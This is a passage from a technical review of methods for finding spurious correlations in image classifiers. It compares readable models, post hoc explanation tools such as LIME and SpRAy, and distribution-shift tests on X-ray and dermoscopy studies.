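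Nobody had planted this shortcut, and no outlines pointed to it, but Nauta and colleagues had reason to expect something similar. They cite *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), in which a network had a 0.78 chance of ranking a random X-ray with a fracture above a random one without. This fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing, after the researchers matched the test X-rays on patient traits and how the hospital took the images.

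The hip study does not report which team member noticed the emergency-room view. Two authors worked at the hospital, and one of its trauma surgeons helped the team compare the prototypes with medical standards. Recognising the view and understanding why it predicts a fracture required knowing how the hospital takes its X-rays. This makes the study the best example among these models of medical knowledge contributing to a discovery. However, the people who read the prototypes had also built and trained the model, and an independent expert might have looked less carefully than they did.

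The prototypes also exposed mistakes in how the datasets were assembled. One prototype for ankle fractures responded to casts and splints. X-rays with casts come from follow-up visits, which the hospital's selection should have excluded, and a model trained on them can learn to treat a cast as a sign of a fracture. Other prototypes responded to text in the corner of some hip X-rays and to rotated text in X-rays of other bones. A prototype for metal parts revealed that one image was obviously mislabelled as "normal".

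Some findings were harder to interpret. The most influential prototype for hip fractures is at the hip joint, although the fracture is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the model may be detecting signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age and plausibly predict fractures. The patches show which part of the image the model used but not which property of that part, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was relying on a shortcut.

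Clinicians had little chance to make such discoveries themselves. In 2025, Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts* that nobody had yet developed an interface to connect models like PIP-Net with everyday clinical work.

Sun and colleagues tested their readable chest X-ray classifier, Attri-Net, on spurious correlations they had added to a set of X-rays. Attri-Net computes the changes that would make an X-ray look free of a given disease and classifies the X-ray from the map of those changes. Its global explanation combines the average map for each disease with the classifier's weights. Sun and colleagues found that this explanation revealed the shortcuts the model had learned, but they already knew what to look for.

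### Sparse linear layers

A third approach changes only the last layer of an ordinary network. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of everyday objects. Its last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of 2,048 features, which is far too many to inspect. They kept the features and learned a new last layer with an elastic net, a method that penalises large weights. In its simplest form, for *N* pictures with features *X* and targets *y*, it looks for the weights *β* that minimise

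$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term measures the error. The last term sums the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. Raising *λ* sets more of them to zero. With 20 to 30 features per class, the network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 74% to 72%. On ten kinds of scene, it fell further, from 83% to 77%.

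A short list of features also summarises the sparse layer more accurately than it does the original layer. Using only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, the sparse ImageNet model still scored 70%, and without those ten it scored 11%. The original layer scored 58% with only its top ten features and 55% without them, so a reader who inspected only those ten would have missed much of what the original network relied on.

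Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could use the sparse layer. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each task showed five features that the model used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. Computer-generated pictures that strongly activate each feature were used to represent it. Participants chose which of three photographs best matched the class. Five people saw each of the 2,000 tasks, which were split evenly between the two kinds of layer.

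With the sparse layer, participants chose the photograph that the model scored highest in 63% of tasks. With the original layer they did so in 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Participants using the sparse layer beat chance even when the right photograph showed an object from another class, so they weren't just guessing the class and looking for it. Wong and colleagues used a network trained to resist small changes in its input because its features are easier to visualise, so ordinary networks may be harder to interpret.

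In a second experiment, the researchers looked for spurious correlations. From each model, they drew 1,000 pairs of classes that shared an important feature, such as marimbas and ice lollies, and showed participants the three photographs from each class that most activated the feature. Participants said whether the six photographs shared a visual pattern, described it, and judged for each class whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. The researchers counted patterns in the surroundings as spurious. They used two classes because photographs of a single class have so much in common that the relevant pattern is hard to isolate.

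Participants identified the shared pattern in 20% more cases for the model with the sparse layer. They marked some patterns as surroundings, including chain-link fences for baseball players and water for snorkels. Wong and colleagues tested these patterns by editing a fence or water into photographs of other things. The sparse model changed its prediction to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", and the original network sometimes did too.

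Nobody had told the participants about fences or water, so this comes closer to an open search for faults than the tests on Waterbirds and skin lesions. But they knew from the questions what kind of thing to look for, and the photographs narrowed the search to one feature. The participants were not experts, and they needed no special training to know that a fence is not part of a baseball player. For X-rays, the method would need reviewers with medical training, because deciding whether a shadow is caused by the disease is a medical judgement. Wong and colleagues don't say which of the correlations other researchers already knew about.

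A third experiment examined the model's errors. For 5,673 misclassified photographs, about a quarter of the errors, switching off a single feature was enough to remove the wrong answer. Participants saw a sample of these photographs without being told the true or predicted class. They judged that the responsible feature was present in 71% of them, compared with 17% for randomly chosen features. So people could often see what had misled the model once the researchers had picked out the photograph and the feature.

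The paper's clearest unexpected finding is about a classifier of toxic comments. Other researchers had retrained it to stop treating the names of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. By reading the sparse layer, Wong and colleagues found that the retrained model now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless, a fault the retraining had apparently introduced. Adding "christianity" to a toxic comment changed the sparse model's answer to "non-toxic" 74% of the time, and the original model's 62% of the time. The people reading the model in this case were machine learning researchers.

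### Designs from 2026

Few developers have run experiments with human readers. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that used rules, logic or similar symbols to explain or constrain deep networks, and found that few had human subjects. The latest designs use more elaborate rules, but developers have mostly tested them for accuracy, compactness and agreement with a network.

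*LogicCBMs* adds a layer of logic gates to a concept bottleneck model. Each gate takes two concepts, usually paired at random, and learns which of 16 logical operations to apply. The operations work on scores between 0 and 1. For example, "A implies B" becomes

$$1 - A + AB,$$

which is 1 whenever A is 0. One gate for the class "raft" expresses roughly that waves imply the use of tools. A raft on a still pond has a score near 0 for waves, so it satisfies the condition whether or not any tools are in sight. Another gate, for conference rooms, requires both glass and an audience or neither. An expert would find these conditions strange, but the strangeness may come from the random pairing and need not mean that the model has learned a shortcut.

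The supplementary experiments for *LogicCBMs* measure accuracy, how similar the concept scores are within a class, and how much the model's confidence changes when someone corrects its most misleading concept. On a dataset of 100 everyday classes, the confidence change was 0.41 for the LogicCBM and 0.08 for an ordinary bottleneck model. None of these experiments tests whether a reader can find a bias.

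*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets its rules from language models. One model lists what appears in a sample of training pictures, and another uses the list to write rules of up to three conditions for each class. For a new picture, a third model estimates how likely each condition is to hold. A rule's score is the lowest of these estimates among its conditions, and each class takes the score of its best rule. The system then averages the class score with the probability given by an opaque classifier. In one example, the opaque classifier gives a type of white blood cell called a basophil a probability of 0.48, the best rule scores 0.95, and the average with equal weights is about 0.72.

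Sinha and colleagues tested the system on five image collections, measuring its accuracy and whether the conditions in its rules appear in the pictures. With one of the opaque classifiers, accuracy rose from 41% to 57% on satellite photographs but only from 12% to 18% on blood cells. They did not test for bias, and the system is poorly suited to finding it because the rules are based on a language model's account of what distinguishes the classes. If the opaque classifier relied on a stain at the edge of the slide, nothing in the procedure would put the stain into a rule.

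AtomEx is a post hoc method, although its output looks much like PIP-Net's scoring sheet. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, take a trained vision transformer and, for one class at a time, learn to divide pictures into recurring groups of regions. A group earns points if it covers more than a set share of the picture. If $a_k$ is the share that group *k* covers, $m_k$ its threshold and $p_k$ its points, the card accepts the picture when

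$$\sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{1}[a_k > m_k] \ge T,$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The card for beagles, which requires 6 points, treats two dogs as follows.

| Group | Share needed | Points | Beagle | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 0.64% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Paws and legs | 0.86% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Muzzle and face | 4.82% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ears | 0.67% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
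| Neck and back | 1.28% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 11 | 4 |

The black dog has a head, but the "head" group doesn't respond to it. Tredowicz and colleagues named the groups by looking at them, so the names have the same weakness as the labels in NeSyFOLD.

Over 20 randomly chosen classes, the cards reached a fidelity of 98.4%, with equal weight given to pictures the network accepts and pictures it rejects. This figure overstates how well the cards match the network, because most of the rejected pictures were easy. On pictures from the five most similar classes, the cards rejected only 62% of those the network rejected. When the researchers replaced part of a picture so that the network changed its answer, the card's answer rarely changed. The cards are therefore open to Rudin's objection that a short rule can match a network on almost every ordinary picture and still fail to describe how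 it decides.

Tredowicz and colleagues report only one suspicious item. Their card for school buses includes five groups of bus parts, such as yellow panels and rows of windows, and a sixth group that covers the road beneath the bus. A reader could reasonably suspect that the network uses the road as a shortcut. The researchers mention the road only as a sign that the groups include context, and their main experiments don't test whether the network relies on it. Elsewhere in the study, a children's heart specialist looked at groups for ultrasound videos and judged that they covered most of a heart defect. This review checked whether the groups make medical sense, but didn't look for bias.

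For each of three classes, participants in a user study looked at a card with six solved examples and then predicted the network's answers for eight new photographs. They were right 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. On the photographs where the card disagreed with the network, they followed the card and matched the network only 30% of the time.

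## The view that opaque classifiers can be audited as they are

An expert can read a classifier's rules only if it was built to have them. But a hospital may have to judge a network that its staff already use, or one that outsiders can query but not inspect. Replacing that network with a readable model doesn't show what the original does. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) adds that a concept bottleneck model can itself learn spurious correlations in the layer that detects its concepts. The paper favors leaving the model unconstrained and searching it for shortcuts.

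### The husky and the wolf

The best-known demonstration that this can work involves a wolf classifier that relied on snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it to test LIME, a method that explains a single prediction of any classifier. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of patches and records the classifier's answer each time. It then fits a weighted sum to those answers. If $g(z)$ is the probability of "wolf" for an altered picture *z*, and $z'_i$ is 1 when patch *i* is visible and 0 when it is hidden, LIME looks for the weights *w* that minimise

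$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(g(z) - \sum_i w_i z'_i\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to altered pictures that resemble the original. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation. If hiding the snow lowers the probability of "wolf" much more than hiding the animal does, the snow gets the largest weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier by hand-picking 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

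The participants, 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right and mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same ten pictures and answered again.

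| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped a lot, although some of the change may come from looking at the pictures twice, since no group looked twice without explanations. The two mistakes were also a strong hint. If 5% of the pictures in a collection break the pattern, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time.

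Another experiment in the same paper used people without machine learning training and a fault that nobody had planted. Two opaque classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first scored 94% on test messages and 57% on newly collected web pages, while the second scored 89% and 69%. The first had learned from author names and message headers, which the researchers had largely removed from the second's training data. Online workers who saw explanations from both classifiers were good at picking the second, whereas choosing by test score would have meant picking the first.

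In both experiments, the researchers supplied a small set of explanations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues had a program that chose examples covering the words a classifier used most. They left a version for pictures to future work, so an auditor with 10,000 pictures still had to decide which ones to explain.

### The horse and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe an accidental shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 pictures. They compared a deep network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of many small patches, and found that both were very accurate.

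The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The shares $R_p$ that reach the pixels add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

Of two models trained for the same task, a deep network and an older model, only the older one relied on a shortcut to recognize horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. On some of these pictures, the deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting out the tag weakened the older model's "horse" decision considerably and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

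Examining heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to sort them. It makes a heat map for every picture of interest, shrinks the maps to the same size and compares them in pairs. Delzer and Bender, who re-tested SpRAy in 2026, give the similarity of two heat maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

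which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. A clustering program groups the maps by these similarities. It also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two neighbouring ones suggests that the maps form clearly separate groups. A person then looks at the groups.

SpRAy sorted the older model's heat maps for horse pictures into four groups. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding surroundings. The maps in the remaining two highlighted the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position. If so, SpRAy should work best for cues that stay in one place, and it might scatter maps that highlight a patch of snow over many groups, since the snow can be anywhere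 in the picture.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the edges of others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. This is the best evidence for auditing opaque models as they are, because the audit found a real fault that nobody suspected and required no changes to the network.

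Reviewers have to label SpRAy's groups themselves and decide which are faults. Almost anyone would object to a classifier relying on the tag, but hurdles do tend to appear near horses, so reviewers have to judge whether they are acceptable evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues think that even people without domain knowledge can use heat maps to notice erratic behaviour. That is plausible when a heat map highlights the corner of an image, but less so when it highlights a shadow in a lung.

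### Black people and the class "basketball"

Heat maps show where a cue is, which doesn't help much if the cue is a property of the people in the picture. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, found such a bias by sorting whole pictures. They took a network trained on ImageNet and altered each picture slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error, repeating the step up to ten times. Pictures still classified correctly after ten steps fit what the network had learned about the class well, while those misclassified after one step fit it badly. Stock and Cisse then counted who appeared in a selection of each kind of picture for the class "basketball".

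| "Basketball" pictures | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 53% | 55% |
| Still correct after ten steps | 78% | 44% |
| Wrong after one step | 20% | 90% |

They also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was skin colour. The network classified every photograph of a Black person as "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels. The photographs in each pair also differ in other ways, so this test isolates the effect of a single feature less well than pasting a tag onto a car, but its result agrees with the counts.

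Stock and Cisse say the cause is unclear, but suggest that Black people may be more common in this class than in the rest of ImageNet. *Auditing ImageNet* (2019) repeats this hypothesis in arguing for records of who appears in such collections. If 53% of basketball pictures but only 5% of the others showed a Black person, Black people would be about ten times as common in basketball pictures, and a network could use that difference to reduce its error even though the class itself looks balanced.

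The procedure only sorts the pictures, so a person has to think of what to count. Stock and Cisse concentrated on race because people can easily spot it, and they expect the network to have many other biases. For example, they mention that it often labels street lamps against a blue sky as traffic lights. Readable rules might have hidden the basketball bias, because if the labels came from a list of objects, as in NeSyFOLD, a filter that responded to skin colour would probably be named "person".

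### From heat maps to words

Later methods produce words, so the auditor no longer has to work out what a group of pictures has in common. B2T (bias-to-text), which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2024) present in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, starts from a classifier's mistakes. For each class, one program writes captions for the misclassified pictures and another extracts common keywords from the captions. B2T then scores each keyword with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text:

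$$\text{score}(a) = \text{sim}(a, \text{wrong}) - \text{sim}(a, \text{correct}).$$

Here sim is the average similarity between keyword *a* and either the pictures the classifier got wrong or those it got right. For waterbirds in the Waterbirds benchmark, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored −0.17. "Bird" fits the correct and incorrect pictures about equally well, so it doesn't help explain the errors.

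B2T returned the keyword "flower" for ImageNet pictures of ants that the classifier had labelled as bees. The classifier was CLIP itself, which picks the class name that best fits the picture. On Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household objects from countries with different incomes, the keywords included "cave" for wardrobes and "fire" for stoves. The classifier had a class bias, failing to recognise wardrobes and stoves in poorer homes, where wardrobes often stand in dark rooms and stoves often burn an open fire.

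A keyword can have several causes, and Kim and colleagues leave the final judgement to the user. "Bee" appeared for pictures labelled "fly" because the pictures showed bees, so the labels were wrong. "Baby" appeared for stethoscopes that the classifier mistook for dummies, a mistake Kim and colleagues consider reasonable because the two look alike. For people with blond hair the keyword was "man", which means the classifier often failed on blond men. The user has to work out the shortcut behind those failures, a link between blond hair and women. Kim and colleagues also warn that captioning programs trained on web pictures may not describe medical images well, which would limit B2T in the field where expert reviewers have the most to offer.

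Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, describe mistakes with logical rules, which can express combinations of properties that a single keyword cannot. They use YOLOv5, an object-detection network, and turn each picture into a structured list of its objects and their properties. A rule learner then searches for rules that cover the pictures the network got wrong but not those it got right. They tried three learners, including FOLD-R++, a relative of the program that generates NeSyFOLD's rules.

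These rules describe when the network fails but don't explain how it decides. In one example, the researchers made utility bikes, which look like mountain bikes, rare in the training pictures. A rule such as "wrong if there is a utility bike" would direct an engineer to the right pictures, but the engineer would still have to find out whether the frame, the handlebars or something else caused the errors. As in the husky experiment, the researchers created the weak spots themselves, so they knew in advance which rules they hoped to find.

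### Looking for shortcuts that cause no mistakes

Păduraru and colleagues object that searching a classifier's mistakes reveals a shortcut only if the test images include cases where the shortcut fails. If every wolf in the test set stood on snow and no husky did, a classifier that detected only snow would make no mistakes, and B2T would have no captions of misclassified images to analyze.

Their own method, BEE, looks at how training changes a classifier's weights. CLIP represents words and pictures as lists of numbers that can be compared directly. BEE adds a last layer to CLIP in which the weights for each class start out as CLIP's representation of the class name. Training then shifts those weights towards whatever helps to predict the class. If $w_k$ is the list of weights for class *k* after training and *c* represents a concept, the score is

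$$w_k \cdot c - \min_{k'} \left(w_{k'} \cdot c\right),$$

which is high for a concept that is close to one class and far from at least one other.

For the class "fire truck", one such concept was "firemen". To test it, Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised every peafowl on its own but only 5.3% of those with firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck", although none contained a fire truck. Other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse with firemen in the picture. ResNet-50, a standard one, fell from 100% to 30%, which suggests that the link comes from ImageNet, not CLIP. ImageNet's validation set has only about 50 pictures per class, so it is unlikely to include a peafowl among firemen.

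Before ranking concepts, BEE uses a language model and a dictionary database to remove any that describe a class. It treats the rest as unrelated to the classes. An auditor should check that step, because a remaining concept can still be relevant to a class. Firemen, for example, are fairly good evidence for a fire truck that is partly out of view. BEE also comes close to a readable model, because it interprets the weights of a simple last layer, as Wong and colleagues did with their sparse layers.

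Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, search the data without examining a model at all. Their program takes captions for the whole collection, extracts phrases such as "a young man" and groups those with similar meanings into features. It then measures how strongly each pair of features goes together. If $x_{11}$ is the number of pictures whose captions mention both features, $x_{00}$ the number that mention neither, and $x_{10}$ and $x_{01}$ the numbers that mention only one, the measure is

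$$\phi = \frac{x_{11}x_{00} - x_{10}x_{01}}{\sqrt{(x_{11}+x_{10})(x_{01}+x_{00})(x_{11}+x_{01})(x_{10}+x_{00})}}.$$

With the 95 wolves and 5 huskies on snow from the earlier example, $\phi$ for "wolf" and "snow" is 0.90. Correlations in real datasets can be much weaker. In a collection of everyday scenes, 92% of the kite pictures also show people, but $\phi$ for the two is only 0.10 because people are common throughout the collection and kites are rare. A classifier trained to find kites was right on 97.9% of the kite pictures with people and 94.7% of those without. The correlation between televisions and chairs reduced accuracy more. A television classifier was right on 73% of the pictures with a chair but no television, compared with an average of 89% across the four combinations of the two objects being present or absent.

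Zhang and colleagues needed those trained classifiers to check whether a model uses the links. They also ask a person to review the list of pairs first, since many are harmless, such as "teeth" and "smile", which naturally go together in face pictures. The search can find only what the captions mention, so it would probably miss a small copyright tag or blue padding.

### Does rare co-occurrence make a feature spurious?

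Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, claim that their method finds spurious correlations automatically, without human annotation. They train a second network to reproduce part of a vision transformer's computation with a dictionary of 6,144 features. Only a few features can be active at once, which encourages each to respond to something a person could name.

The connection from feature *s* to a later feature *t* has a weight $w_{s\to t}$, which comes from the second network and is the same for every picture. Chen and colleagues multiply it by how often the two features are active together:

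$$\hat w_{s\to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times w_{s\to t}.$$

The resulting map of features and connections is called a concept circuit. In a test on 50 ImageNet classes, neutralising the ten most strongly connected features for each class reduced the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet from 70% to 44%. Neutralising random features reduced it to 66%. The circuits therefore contain features that the transformer uses, whereas captions and keywords cannot show whether it uses a feature.

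To find shortcuts, they pick the feature that most influences a class and count how often other features are active alongside it in pictures of that class. They then classify the other features as follows.

| | Often active with the class | Rarely active with the class |
|---|---|---|
| Strong connection | causal | spurious |
| Weak connection | not distinctive | – |

This approach identified "graffiti" as a spurious feature for freight cars and "bird feeder" as one for hummingbirds. Both examples are convincing, since neither feature is part of what defines its class.

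However, a feature that rarely co-occurs with a class is not necessarily spurious. A sign on an X-ray might appear in 1% of patients with a disease and in nobody else. A network that relied on the sign would be using sound medical evidence, but the sign would count as spurious under this test.

The test can also miss real shortcuts. Snow appears behind 95% of the wolves in the earlier example, so the table would list it as causal. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by counting across three collections of pictures, which would help if the wolves in the other two stood on grass. But photographers may favour snow in every collection, and an X-ray department may have no second collection. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite rule and treat frequent co-occurrence as the warning sign. A typical shortcut fits both rules, because it often appears with the class in the training pictures and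 rarely does elsewhere. To use either rule, somebody has to decide which pictures represent "elsewhere".

The search for spurious features also has a technical problem, because it focuses on the cases where interference is most likely. Chen and colleagues note that interference between features that rarely occur together can produce large raw weights, so they multiply the weights by co-occurrence. The search picks out cases where this product is large but co-occurrence is low, which requires a very large raw weight.

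Naming the features also requires human judgement. A person has to look at the pictures that activate a feature before calling it "graffiti", and Chen and colleagues list this among their limitations. They report results for only two classes, and in both the feature matches one that earlier researchers had found. Their method automates the ranking of candidate features, which is useful for a model with thousands of them, but a person still has to decide whether each candidate is a fault.

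### Auditing a model through its answers alone

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo et al., 2026) assumes that the auditor can see only a classifier's probability for each class. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns a probability for the class under study. The language model then revises the description based on whether the probability rose or fell. This repeats for up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, so one class can take roughly four hours.

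UNBOX looks for biases by starting from a hint about the subject, such as "a picture of a bird". Another program describes the pictures that score highly, and UNBOX ranks the words in those descriptions by frequency. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, this produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, words that match the planted backgrounds.

The result is impressive given how little information UNBOX uses, but the words may partly reflect the image generator. A generator prompted for a duck will often draw water around it, so "water" could be frequent even if the background had no effect on the classifier. An auditor would need to compare the classifier's output for the same bird on land and on water before attributing the link to the classifier.

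### What a list of candidates leaves out

People who favour readable models reply that these methods list suspected problems but never show the whole decision procedure. Pasting a tag onto a Ferrari proves that the tag matters but doesn't show what else the classifier uses. An inspection can also miss a problem, as the first inspection of the aeroplane heat maps did. This objection is close to Rudin's argument that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere. By contrast, a reader of the six-line rule-set for roads can see at once that no rule tests for sand.

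The reply is fair, but only to the extent that the rule-set is complete and its labels are correct. If someone had used NeSyFOLD on the network that relied on blue padding, the labelling program would quite possibly have labelled the responsible filter "sky". The expert would have read "aeroplane if sky" and looked for pictures of aeroplanes on the ground, when the fault was in how the software padded the edges of the image.

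## The view that tests on other data find more than explanations do

The blue padding also shows why some researchers would rather test a classifier than interpret it. Changing the padding showed that it mattered, regardless of how a labelling program would have labelled the filter. To test a classifier, researchers change the images in this way or use new ones from other sources, then check whether accuracy falls.

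Explanations show what a classifier uses but not which of those uses are mistakes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point about networks that detect COVID-19. Heat maps showed the networks' reliance on the markers for the left and right side of the body in the same way as their reliance on cloudy areas in the lungs. Telling which was a mistake required knowing where the X-rays came from and what radiologists look at. But a fall in accuracy on other data is itself the harm that people worry about, and testers can measure it even if a company keeps the classifier's workings secret.

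Tests on other data also show which spurious correlations do the most harm. *SpurBreast* (2025) describes breast MRI scans selected so that features such as the patient's ethnicity correlated with the diagnosis. Networks trained on scans where the diagnosis correlated with ethnicity, menopause or type of surgery still scored above 70% on scans without that correlation, while some other correlations lowered scores much more. An expert who saw all of these features in a rule-set would probably object to every one and wouldn't know which to fix first.

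### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives each network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without.

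| Trained on | New patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The first two networks did clearly worse on X-rays from each other's hospital. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

The network trained on both sources has the best score, 0.931 on the combined test patients, but that score is suspicious because the network scored only 0.805 on patients from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from NIH. The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A program that ignored the picture and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of (*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2, the same formula as the snow detector's accuracy, if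 ties count as half. Here *p* is the share of X-rays with pneumonia that come from Mount Sinai, and *q* is the share of those without pneumonia that do. In the full collection *p* is 0.91 and *q* is 0.20, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking on the test patients.

A network can use the hospital to predict pneumonia only if it can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. They then built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changing only how unevenly the cases were split between the two.

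| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on patients from the hospitals they were trained on, and the worse they tended to do on patients from Indiana. This result, obtained by changing the data, is very good evidence that the networks relied on which hospital an image came from. Their drop in performance on outside patients was the first sign of the problem, and this experiment explained the drop.

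Finding the visual cue was harder. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden which hospital the image came from. The networks could also distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. Zech and colleagues later learned that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive held the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, though someone who worked in that radiology department could probably have told them at the start.

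### COVID-19 and the origin of the X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on data with an even worse version of this problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such detectors by training them on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from NIH without the disease. All the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly.

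The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources as their training data, but their performance fell by half on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the fall. The performance of simpler models fell just as much. They also considered whether the gap arose because the Spanish patients, who were diagnosed by a laboratory test, often had nothing visible on the X-ray. The gap remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

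The researchers needed explanations to identify the cause. Heat maps often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. An image generator trained to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it also tended to add or remove markers. The researchers then swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

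DeGrave and Janizek were medical students working towards doctorates in computer science, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their medical knowledge helped them judge the heat maps. Almost anyone would question a map that highlighted an arrow, but some maps highlighted the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, and to question those, a viewer has to know that radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19.

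Experts may help more at an earlier stage, when they assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used programs that each look for one kind of misleading difference between X-rays with and without COVID-19. The programs found differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular collection from computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

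### Ink on the skin

Sometimes testers can change only the suspected cue. Winkler and colleagues, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 skin lesions, 23 of them melanomas, before and after drawing on the skin with a surgical pen. They also cropped the marked photographs to leave out the ink.

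| Photographs | Melanomas recognised, of 23 | Benign lesions called melanoma, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

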